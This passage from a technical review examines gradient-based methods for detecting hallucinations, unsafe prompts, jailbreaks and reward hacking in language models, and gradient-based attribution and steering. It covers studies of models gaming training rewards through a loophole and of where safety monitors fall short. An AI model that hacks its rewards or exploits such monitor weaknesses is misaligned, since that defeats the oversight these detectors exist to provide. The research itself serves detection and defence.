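Several statements in the paper don't match its tables. Kamat and colleagues write that Grad Detect beats semantic entropy by 10 to 12 points of accuracy, but the differences in their accuracy table are 3.2 to 5.8 points. The activation probe scores below plain confidence for all eleven models, in both accuracy and AUROC, though they write that it outperforms all the output-level methods by 2 to 6 points.

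That second mismatch undermines their main argument, that gradients contain more information than activations. Their probe reads one layer, while Grad Detect combines all of them. The probe also does worse than the highest output probability, so it is a poor test of what activations offer. The gap of 0.09 to 0.14 in AUROC between the two methods could come from the gradients, the additional layers, or a badly chosen or trained probe.

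Kamat and colleagues also claim that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. The last five layers alone keep 98 to 99% of the full accuracy, but the first five alone keep 96 to 97%, so the signal is hardly concentrated at the end. These percentages overstate both results, because guessing already achieves 50% accuracy. For the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the accuracy above guessing is 26.2 points with all layers, 25.1 with the last five and 24.0 with the first five. Early-layer gradients may do well because the error vector passes back through every later layer before reaching them. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the early layers computed anything about correctness during the forward pass.

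The results are also more regular than one would normally expect from separately trained and tested classifiers, and the paper gives no explanation. For each of the eleven models, accuracy is exactly 0.2 points lower with only the last twenty layers than with all layers, and exactly 0.5 points lower with only the last ten. Accuracy on TruthfulQA is 0.3 or 0.4 points below accuracy on TriviaQA for every model. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and half of them were used for the reference gradients. With the remaining 408 or fewer, sampling error alone should be about 2 points. The models also get different questions right, so their balanced question sets would differ.

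The three-way task raises a similar problem. For the same Qwen model, accuracy is 98.2% on abstention, 76.2% on correctness and 75.1% when the classifier must choose among all three outcomes. If the three classes are equal in size, applying the two separate classifiers in sequence should give about 82%, because a third of the cases are abstentions, which are easy to recognise. Kamat and colleagues instead take the small difference between 76.2% and 75.1% as confirmation that the third class adds almost no error.

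The paper describes splitting the examples evenly into reference and training sets, but mentions no separate test set. The main tables also report the "best category", although the choice of reference and reply changes accuracy by less than 2 points. Until someone replicates the experiment, a lead of 3 to 6 points over semantic entropy is weak evidence.

### Errors or difficult questions?

Even if the numbers are right, Grad Detect may be measuring how hard a question is rather than detecting errors in the answer. Its loss is computed on "Sure" or "Unfortunately", not on the model's answer. A score computed from the question alone can still predict whether the answer will be correct, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives only one answer per question. But models make more errors on questions about an obscure village than on questions about Paris, and a detector can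 use this difference without any information about the particular answer.

One could test this by having the model answer the same question several times with random sampling. Some answers would be right and others wrong, but Grad Detect would give them all the same score, so its AUROC within a single question would be 0.5. A classifier trained on the text of the questions, or on a different model's gradients, would show how much of the result comes from difficulty in general. Kamat and colleagues report no such control. An estimate of difficulty would still be useful, for instance for deciding when a model should look something up, but a user could not use it to choose between two answers to the same question.

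A model that is about to decline often starts with a word like "Unfortunately", so the probability of that word should be a good and even simpler predictor of abstention. The loss on the fixed reply is minus the logarithm of this probability, and the forward pass produces it before any gradient is computed. The paper compares its method with others only for predicting correctness, so it does not show whether the gradient predicts abstention better than the loss does.

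Kamat and colleagues also report no test of whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. They infer from the similar accuracy on four datasets that the signal is independent of the domain, but similar accuracy could equally come from four detectors that each learned something specific to their own dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports as its main finding that detectors that read activations fail on unfamiliar data, and gradient detectors need the same test.

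The paper states that Grad Detect increases running time to 1.5 to 2 times normal. On a model with 3 billion weights, a forward pass took 45 milliseconds, while the total with Grad Detect was 68 milliseconds for the last five layers and 92 for all of them. Generating an answer requires a forward pass for every token, so the relative increase would be smaller for long answers. But the paper's appendix gives 2 to 4 hours to process 1,000 samples on a model of that size with the same kind of processor, or 7 to 14 seconds per sample. Each sample needs two replies, so this is about 4 to 7 seconds per reply, roughly 40 to 80 times the 92 milliseconds in the timing table.

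### Harmful requests

Before Grad Detect, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) attached "Sure" to prompts and compared gradients to find jailbreak prompts and other unsafe requests. It used the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which is trained to refuse harmful requests and so gives "Sure" a low probability after an unsafe prompt. Xie and colleagues reasoned that raising this probability would mean undoing the refusal training, which should require similar changes to the same weights for every unsafe prompt.

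GradSafe needs only four reference prompts. The two unsafe prompts are requests for fake news about China and, through a jailbreak template, for a pornographic story. The two safe prompts are requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The method computes the gradient for each prompt paired with the reply "Sure" and splits every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices. It averages the two unsafe gradients to form a reference, then keeps the slices where the unsafe prompts' cosine similarity to the reference exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the safe prompts' similarity must be negative on these slices. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns qualify. The score for a new prompt is its gradient's average similarity to the reference over the selected slices.

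Two examples are very few for this selection. Even two perpendicular gradients of equal length have a similarity of 0.71 to their own average, so some slices will qualify by chance. The selection still raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) from 0.633 to 0.755 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. AUPRC averages the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe across all levels of strictness, and its maximum is 1.

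Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to detect unsafe content, scored 0.635 on the same prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.604. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written to catch overcautious systems, GradSafe scored 0.936, Llama Guard 0.889 and the moderation service 0.779. GPT-4, when asked for a verdict, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest, with an F1 score of 0.921 against 0.900. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The choice of reference prompts affects GradSafe's results somewhat. With randomly drawn pairs of unsafe prompts, its AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042.

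Two further experiments indicate that GradSafe's score depends on the difference between complying and refusing, and on the model having learned to refuse. When Xie and colleagues replaced "Sure" with "I'm Sorry", the AUPRC on XSTest was still 0.914, but with the neutral reply "I" it fell to 0.687. With the version of Llama 2 without refusal training, it fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing.

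This suggests that GradSafe mostly recovers the model's own tendency to refuse. If so, it should work least well on jailbreaks that get past the refusal training, which are the ones that most need detecting. It would also mean that the probability of "Sure", or a probe on the activations just before the reply, might detect unsafe prompts equally well without a backward pass. Xie and colleagues tested neither. They asked Llama 2 directly whether each prompt was safe, and its F1 score was much lower than GradSafe's (0.373 against 0.707 on ToxicChat), mainly because it called so many safe prompts unsafe. GradSafe was clearly better than asking the model, but this comparison doesn't show whether gradients are better than activations.

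*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a successor, GradCoo, which adds a reference for safe prompts and ignores the sign of the similarity so that more weights can contribute. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on the same two benchmarks.

### Gradients of the model's own answer

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid the fixed reply. They differentiate the probability of the answer that the model actually gave, averaged over its tokens. Their starting point is that many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. If the answer's probability varies a lot among these settings, the training data did not determine it firmly. Write $g$ for the gradient of the probability with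 respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty about the weights. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\, g$$

Nobody outside the developer can estimate $\Sigma$ well, because that requires the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. The variance is then proportional to $\|g\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient.

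They tested this score on four language models. For predicting whether an answer was correct, its AUROC was 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, close to guessing. The quantity $p(1-p)$, which needs only a forward pass, scored 0.60 on both. Combining it with the gradient score gave 0.61 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on TruthfulQA, and the improvement from adding the gradient was statistically significant only on TruthfulQA. Asking the model to assess its own answer gave 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA.

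The poor result on trivia has a plausible mathematical cause. If $z_c$ is the score of the chosen token, the derivative of its probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c)$$

This derivative approaches zero as the model becomes certain, as do the derivatives with respect to the other scores. A confident error therefore tends to have a small gradient, just like a confident correct answer. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that in factual recall, a model can be equally confident whether it is right or wrong. They also trained a classifier on the scores from three models and tested it on a fourth. It did no better than chance, and the relation between gradient size and correctness sometimes reversed.

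These AUROCs are not comparable with Grad Detect's. Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on TriviaQA here and 0.74 to 0.81 in the Grad Detect experiments. The two papers differ in their models, labelling and selection of questions, and these differences can evidently shift an AUROC by more than Grad Detect's lead over semantic entropy or the activation probe.

### Comparisons with activations from the same layers

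Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole without doing the intended task, offers a better-matched comparison. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. They counted a response as hacking if it was correct with this hint but wrong with a false one.

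GRIFT computes the loss on the model's entire written reasoning, so the gradient depends on what the model produced. It differentiates with respect to small sets of added weights in the five layers where activations change most. It then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers, scales it to a standard magnitude and sorts the responses into two clusters. A strong language model inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking. The two groups of responses did not differ clearly in length, so GRIFT is less likely to be detecting length alone.

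Wang and colleagues repeated the clustering with activations from the same five layers, and also trained a linear probe on these activations with labels. The F1 scores at four points in training were:

| Training step | GRIFT | Clustered activations | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

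At the first three points, gradients beat activations from the same layers under the same clustering procedure. This is the best evidence so far that a gradient can make a property easier to find. Both clustering methods fail at step 20, when 92% of responses are hacking and the two clusters no longer match the two classes. Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose responses for further training. The model's accuracy without the loophole was then 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose responses at random.

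The scores in the supervised probe's column probably do not reflect a limit on what activations contain. The probe had labels and used the same activations as the clustering, but it did far worse at the first three points, and its score barely changed while the share of hacking responses changed greatly. The most likely explanation is a problem with the probe's training. The clustering result shows that the activations contain usable information about this behaviour, although Wang and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect it.

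A third study has the same weakness. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in individual reasoning steps of an 8-billion-weight model. They replaced its MLPs with trained substitutes that use a few interpretable features at a time, then traced influences back from the output scores to build a graph of each step. A classifier used statistics of each graph, such as its density and the strength of its connections, to detect errors. Its AUROC was 0.76 on logical expressions, 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school mathematics problems.

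Linear probes on the average activations of a step scored only 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. Energy, which is computed from the output scores alone, reached 0.76 on arithmetic and 0.63 on the school problems, so here too the probe scored lower than a simpler forward-pass measure. Zhao and colleagues think their method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a way to study why errors occur. They also found that the patterns that indicate an error are highly specific to the type of task.

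Other researchers report much higher scores from activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA for linear probes and small neural probes on the best layer. Lee, Seo and Lim report 0.952 for simple logistic regression on paired examples in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), with the signal spread over a band of neighbouring layers. These tasks differ from the ones above, and choosing the best layer by its result inflates a score. Still, probes on activations can clearly do better than the last-layer probe's 0.69 to 0.77 or the averaged probe's 0.53 to 0.56.

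None of these studies shows that gradients reveal something a good probe on the same forward pass could not find. A gradient contains no further information about the network, so the practical question is whether a small classifier can get the answer more easily from gradients than from activations. It might, because a backward pass combines the effects of all the later layers, which a linear probe on one layer cannot calculate. Settling this would require training both kinds of detector with the same questions, layers, labels and classifier, adding the plain loss on the reply as a baseline, and testing all three on a dataset not used in training.

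## Does a gradient show what a model represents?

The detectors in the previous sections use gradients as raw material for a score or a classifier. Researchers also use them to explain an output, by estimating how much each word of a prompt or each internal component contributed to it. The simplest method treats the network as if it were linear. Let $f$ be the chosen number, $h$ a list of inputs or activations, and $\delta$ a change in $h$. For small changes,

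$$f(h+\delta)\approx f(h)+\nabla f(h)\cdot\delta$$

The last term is a sum with one product for each entry of $h$, so it gives each entry a share of the predicted change. To explain why $h$ gave a different output from some baseline $h'$, one multiplies each entry of the gradient at $h$ by the corresponding entry of $h - h'$. With a baseline of zero, this is the gradient times the input.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

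Multiplying the gradient by the input can misstate an input's effect, even for a function of one variable. Take $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the attribution is $0\times 2=0$, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Using the gradient at $x=0$ instead gives $1\times 2=2$, twice the real change.

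Many functions in neural networks flatten out, as softmax does when the model is nearly certain. A gradient near zero can therefore mean that an input had no influence, or that it had so much influence that changing it slightly would make almost no difference.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a remedy called integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

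$$\mathrm{IG}_d=(x_d-x'_d)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and $2\times 1/2=1$, which is the actual change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, because integrating a rate of change along a path gives the total change.

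The method needs a baseline and the gradient at many points along the line. With a baseline of 1, the attribution at $x=2$ is 0. This is also correct, because the attribution measures the change in output from the chosen baseline, and the output is the same at both points.

### Attributions from randomized networks

Researchers usually display attributions for images as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the largest attributions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels.

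Randomizing the upper layers changed maps of the plain gradient a great deal. It had little effect on maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input kept some of the image's visible structure because both methods multiply by the image.

Two later papers questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the results, so some failures could be due to the tasks rather than the methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily score well. It also pointed out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers' activations intact, and that large activations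 will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so one should expect maps to stay partly the same.

The test can still expose a method that ignores the weights, but passing it is weak evidence. The plain gradient was almost certain to pass, because backpropagation multiplies by the weights of every layer it goes through.

### Attribution patching

Researchers can check an attribution in a language model by changing the network directly. For example, a good model continues the prompt "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to" with "Maria". In activation patching, researchers run a second prompt with different names, copy the value of one internal component from one run into the other, and recompute the later layers. The change in the output is that component's effect. Each component requires its own forward pass, and even the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention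 heads, which move information between token positions.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradient on one of them. If $M$ is the output score, $a$ a component's activation and $\delta$ the difference between the two runs, the real and estimated effects are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

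The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the real effects for connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as a twofold overestimate.

This interpretation is too strong if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit. Its slope is then the correlation (here $\sqrt{0.27}=0.52$) times the ratio of the two spreads, so the real and estimated effects must have had about the same spread. A connection chosen for its high estimate will on average have about half the estimated effect, but mainly because the estimates are noisy. The paper shows a real overestimate for one extreme connection, where the effect levels off along the path between the prompts.

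*AtP* (2024) identified two ways in which the method misses important components, and proposed a fix for each:

- Attention uses a softmax to decide which earlier tokens a head reads. When nearly all the weight is on one token, the softmax is saturated and its gradient is close to zero. The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched values and use the gradient only for the later steps.
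- A component can have positive and negative effects that nearly cancel in the gradient, so that a small error in either makes the total look negligible. The fix is to drop random parts of the backward pass, which disturbs the cancellation.

The paper also describes how to estimate what the method still misses, by patching random subsets of the components the method ranked as unimportant.

### Correcting for curvature

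Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error from the next term of the Taylor series. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, then

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta+\text{smaller terms}$$

One more backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix $H$. Adding the quadratic term corrects the estimate, and dividing that term's size by the size of $\hat\Delta$ gives a reliability score. Zhang and Wang propose to screen every component with the ordinary estimate and correct the estimate only where the score indicates that it is unreliable.

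The last layer of the three-class classifier is a good test case. The gradient predicted that raising the second activation from 0 to 1 would cut the loss by 0.4, but the actual cut was 0.24. The change moves the three scores by $(1, 0, -1)$, and the second derivative is the variance of these score changes under $p=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, which is $0.8-0.36=0.44$. Subtracting half of that, 0.22, from the predicted cut gives a corrected estimate of 0.18, which reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.06. The reliability score is $0.22/0.4=0.55$, and the actual error was 40% of the first estimate.

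When a change is too large for one correction, Zhang and Wang split it into $K$ smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. With two half-steps, the estimate in the example becomes 0.226 and the error falls from 0.06 to about 0.013, a little under a quarter of its earlier size.

On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. On smaller models, the new method was at least as accurate as integrated gradients and used less computation.

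The correction does not fix the saturation example, because the first and second derivatives are both zero at $x=2$ and the corrected estimate is therefore still zero. Zhang and Wang's procedure would flag the component, since it treats any estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. Finding the effect, however, requires taking enough steps along the path or running a real patch. Their error bounds also assume a smooth function, and the function in the example is not smooth.

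They argue that earlier fixes failed because they accounted for only the curvature of the patched component, when most of the error comes from the layers after it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting neurons with the local curvature produced errors above 750%. This is good evidence against that formula, but it doesn't test the remedy in *AtP*, which recomputes the attention softmax exactly.

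The error may also be concentrated in a few places. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error on the test data. If the same components cause most of the error on most prompts, patching those four exactly would remove most of it with little extra computation.

Even an exact patch can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that interventions can put a network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. Some experiments multiply an internal feature's value by as much as 15. The resulting state may be harmless, or it may activate pathways that play no part in normal operation. In the second case, the measured effect would be real but would not explain the original output.

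### Translating gradients into words

Attribution reduces a gradient to one number per component. Katz and colleagues instead examined the vectors that make up the gradient matrix. Each token contributes the product of a layer input and an error vector. Every row of this product is a multiple of the same vector, so the product has rank 1. The gradient is the sum of these products, so its rank for a prompt of $n$ tokens is at most $n$. An MLP matrix in the largest GPT-2 model has about 10 million entries (1,600 × 6,400), but ten pairs of vectors, containing 80,000 numbers in total, fully describe its gradient for a ten-token prompt.

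Katz and colleagues measured the rank for 100 prompts in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. In every layer except the last, it equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer it was 1, because they computed the loss only on the word after the prompt, and only the last token position can affect that prediction after the final attention step.

"Backward Lens" calls the effect of a training step on an MLP "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the layer's inputs, which changes how strongly the layer's neurons respond to similar inputs later. The update to the second matrix moves the output of those neurons towards the target word.

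To see which words the vectors correspond to, Katz and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to an internal vector and so obtains a score for every word in the vocabulary. For the prompt "Obama grew up in" with "Paris" as the target, the error vectors gave "Paris" in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" in some places. (The target appears at the bottom of the ranking, because training subtracts the gradient.)

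The prominence of "Paris" follows largely from the choice of target. If $e_k$ is the model's output vector for word $k$, the error vector that enters the residual stream at the top is

$$\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,e_k$$

The target's coefficient is $p_t-1$, which is close to −1 for an unlikely word, and its magnitude equals the sum of all the other coefficients. The residual stream carries the gradient back to every earlier layer, where the effects of the later layers are added to it. Finding "Paris" there mostly recovers the word that the researchers put into the loss, and is not evidence that the model associated Obama with Paris.

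The size of the error vectors at each position reveals more about the model. In the largest GPT-2, the vectors were large for the tokens of the sentence's subject in the first layers and for the last token around the second quarter of the layers, and close to zero almost everywhere else. This pattern shows where a small change in the weights would affect the loss most.

An editing experiment also suggests that the target word accounts for much of the error vector's content. Katz and colleagues replaced the vector with the target word's own output vector and updated one MLP matrix without a backward pass. In tests on 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as established editing methods. It did worse than one of them, ROME, at applying the new fact to paraphrased prompts and at leaving other facts unchanged. Projections from the early layers are harder to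 interpret, and Katz and colleagues leave open whether those layers use the same vector space as the output.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

Comparing gradients for two different targets could still help find a concept inside the model. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared this approach with using activations in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion weights. Their 15 tasks covered meaning (such as gender and emotion), facts about cities, the language of a text, grammar, and small symbolic puzzles.

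Each training example has a context, the word that really follows, and an alternative word that changes the concept. For gender, the context might be a sentence about Carl, with "he" as the real word and "she" as the alternative. Drechsel and Herbold recorded one of three signals for both words and used the difference between them:

- the activations in the residual stream at the position of the word, which requires the word to be part of the input
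- the activation gradient of the loss on the word, at the position just before it
- the parameter gradient of the same loss

They turned the differences into a direction for the concept in two ways. The first is to average them. The second, called IEND, is a small network that compresses a signal $S$ to a single number and reconstructs the difference from it:

$$z=\tanh(w_e^{\mathsf T}S+b_e),\qquad \text{difference}\approx b_d+w_d z$$

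The detection score measures how well the result separates examples of the concept from neutral text and from rival classes. It is the lowest of up to four measures, two of them AUROCs, so a method has to do well on all of them. The intervention score is the average of how much adding the direction to the activations or weights raises the probability of the target word and how much subtracting it lowers that probability. A score of 0.10 means an average change of ten percentage points. Drechsel and Herbold limited the strength of the intervention so that a measure of general language modelling kept at least 99% of its value.

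The paper plots most of its overall means without printing them. Averaging its printed scores for four models (Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Qwen-3.5-2B and Mistral-7B) over eight tasks gives:

| Signal | Method | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Average difference (CAA) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Activations | IEND | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Activations | Logistic probe | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Activation gradients | Average difference (CAGA) | 0.87 | 0.12 |
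| Activation gradients | IEND | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Parameter gradients | Average difference (CGA) | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Parameter gradients | IEND (GRADIEND) | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Activations were better for detection, and gradients were about twice as good for intervention when the simple average was used. Drechsel and Herbold report the same pattern across all ten models. The more complicated IEND method usually made detection worse without improving gradient-based intervention.

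The paper also tested sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoders had the lowest mean intervention score, 0.050. Their individual scores are less certain because two tables in the paper disagree. For gender in Pythia-70M, one gives an intervention score of 0.131 and the other 0.078.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On the puzzle about Carl and Maria, both CAA and CGA detected the right name perfectly in Mistral-7B, but CAA's direction changed that name's probability by only 0.006, compared with 0.423 for CGA. For gender in the same model, CAA had the stronger effect, at 0.376 compared with 0.249 for CGA. No method had much effect on the language of the text.

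### Why gradients are better for intervention

Gradients have an advantage partly because of how the test works. The gradient of the loss on "she" gives the direction in which a small change alters the probability of "she" fastest, and the intervention score measures that same probability. Subtracting the gradient for one word from the gradient for the other makes this connection even more direct. In the three-class example, subtracting the error for the second label from the error for the first gives $(-1, 1, 0)$, because the prediction $p$ cancels out.

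At the top of a language model, ignoring a normalization step, the difference between the two activation gradients is therefore the difference between the output vectors of the two words. It is the same in every context, so it contains no information about the model's current state. In earlier layers, the difference depends on the context through the Jacobian. Such a direction is useful for changing the next word, but that doesn't show that the model normally stores gender along it.

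The choice of layers also affected the comparison. For methods based on averages, Drechsel and Herbold chose the layers that gave the best detection on validation data and used the same layers for intervention. Compared with using all layers, using the best single layer for detection lowered CAA's intervention score by 0.028 on average and raised CAGA's by 0.072. When both used all layers, CAGA's advantage largely disappeared. Parameter gradients stayed ahead, so their result is more robust. A fairer comparison would choose each method's layers for intervention separately.

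The tests cover only the next word. They don't show whether a direction would keep influencing a long answer or affect related behaviour that doesn't depend on the chosen word.

### Which word should a monitor supply?

All the targeted methods need a candidate word, but the word enters them in different places. The real and alternative examples share the same preceding text, so the difference between their activations before the word is zero. The activation methods therefore work only once the word is in the input. The gradient methods can work one position earlier because the word enters through the loss.

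An observer can compute a gradient for "he" and another for "she" from the same internal state, so a gradient doesn't predict which word the model will write. The probabilities from the forward pass already show which word is more likely.

The detection scores also depend on supplied words. With "he" or "she" in the input or the loss, detecting gender is close to recognizing which of the two words the experimenter supplied, so CAA's perfect score in Pythia-70M is unsurprising. Key-value lookup is more informative because the context alone determines which word is correct, as with "white" after "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 =". CAA's detection score on this task was 0.45 in Pythia-70M, 0.76 in GPT-2 and nearly 1.00 in Qwen-3.5-2B, which suggests that the larger model's activations encode whether the word is correct.

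When a monitor runs on a deployed model, no experimenter supplies the word for the gradient. The monitor can use a word the model has already written, but the model also processes that word in its next forward pass, which produces the activations without extra computation. To act before the word is written, a gradient monitor would need a backward pass for each candidate word it considered. GradSafe could use "Sure" for every prompt because refusing and complying usually begin with different words. For a property like dishonesty, there may be no suitable candidate, since a lie can begin with any word.

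Sparse autoencoders learn their features without paired examples, so Drechsel and Herbold could also select features at the position just before the word. This worsened detection in all ten models but raised the mean intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075. The position therefore explains part of the gap in intervention scores, but gradients still scored much higher.

The restriction on activations comes from pairing two words with the same context. A probe trained on many different contexts, each labelled with what the model wrote next, could use the activations before the word and wouldn't need a candidate when in use. An observer could also compute a direction from gradients in advance and compare it with the activations for each new input. Drechsel and Herbold compared gradient directions only with other gradients, so their detection scores don't show how well a comparison with activations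 would work.

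## Can gradients be computed in advance and read in the forward pass?

The Jacobian lens compares a language model's activations on a new input with gradients that a developer has averaged over many texts in advance. It ranks the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. It builds on the logit lens, which Katz and colleagues used to translate error vectors into words.

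### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The output step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. The lens works fairly well in late layers, because much of the vector passes through the remaining layers unchanged. Earlier layers often store the same information along different directions, and the top-ranked tokens there tend to be meaningless.

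Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" by the first entry of a two-entry vector, a later layer adds a copy of that entry to the second, and $W_U$ reads the score for "spider" from the second. For the activation $h = (3, 0)$, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, although the final score will be 3. The Jacobian from the middle layer to the final one corrects this:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=(3,3)$$

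Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it on Claude, the language models of the AI company Anthropic. They build it as follows:

1. Run a text of 128 tokens through the model.
2. Take one entry of the final residual stream, add it up over all positions, and backpropagate from this sum to every earlier layer. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the gradient at a position contains its effects on that position and all later ones.
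3. Repeat this for every entry of the final residual stream. Each entry gives one row of the Jacobian.
4. Average the matrices over the positions in the text and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data.
5. Store one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.

A model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream would need about four million backward passes for this, but only once. For a new activation $h_\ell$, the lens replaces all the later layers with the stored matrix:

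$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The stored matrix covers the whole output, and $W_U$ turns the result into scores for every token at once, so the method doesn't need a stand-in target or a candidate word.

If $w_q$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $q$, that word's score before rescaling is

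$$w_q^{\mathsf T}J_\ell h_\ell=v_q\cdot h_\ell,\qquad v_q=J_\ell^{\mathsf T}w_q$$

The lens vector $v_q$ is the activation gradient of the word's score, averaged over the 1,000 texts. The lens therefore multiplies a gradient by an activation, like the simplest attribution method, except that the gradient comes from other texts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, to first order, $v_q$ is still the direction that raises the word's score fastest on average across contexts. It may not have the same effect in a particular context.

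### What the average leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over texts because a Jacobian from one text reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept in words and how it uses the concept in that particular text. The average is meant to keep only the general tendency.

Averaging can also cancel out strong effects. Suppose a one-unit change in some direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens doesn't show this direction, although it matters in every context. The lens does show a direction that raises the score by only 0.5 every time. Ordinary questions could reverse the sign of an effect. Evidence for a statement should raise the score of "yes" if the question is whether the statement is true, and lower it if the question is whether the statement is false.

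Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the strength with which the average matrix responds to a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the direction's effect. The second, $\rho_\tau$, is the share that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text, and the third, $\rho_c$, is the share that remains after averaging over texts. The reversing direction has $a=2$ but $\rho_c=0$, and the steady one has $a=0.5$ and both shares equal to 1. If the reversing direction reversed in only a quarter of contexts, $\rho_c$ would be 0.5 and the average effect would be 1.

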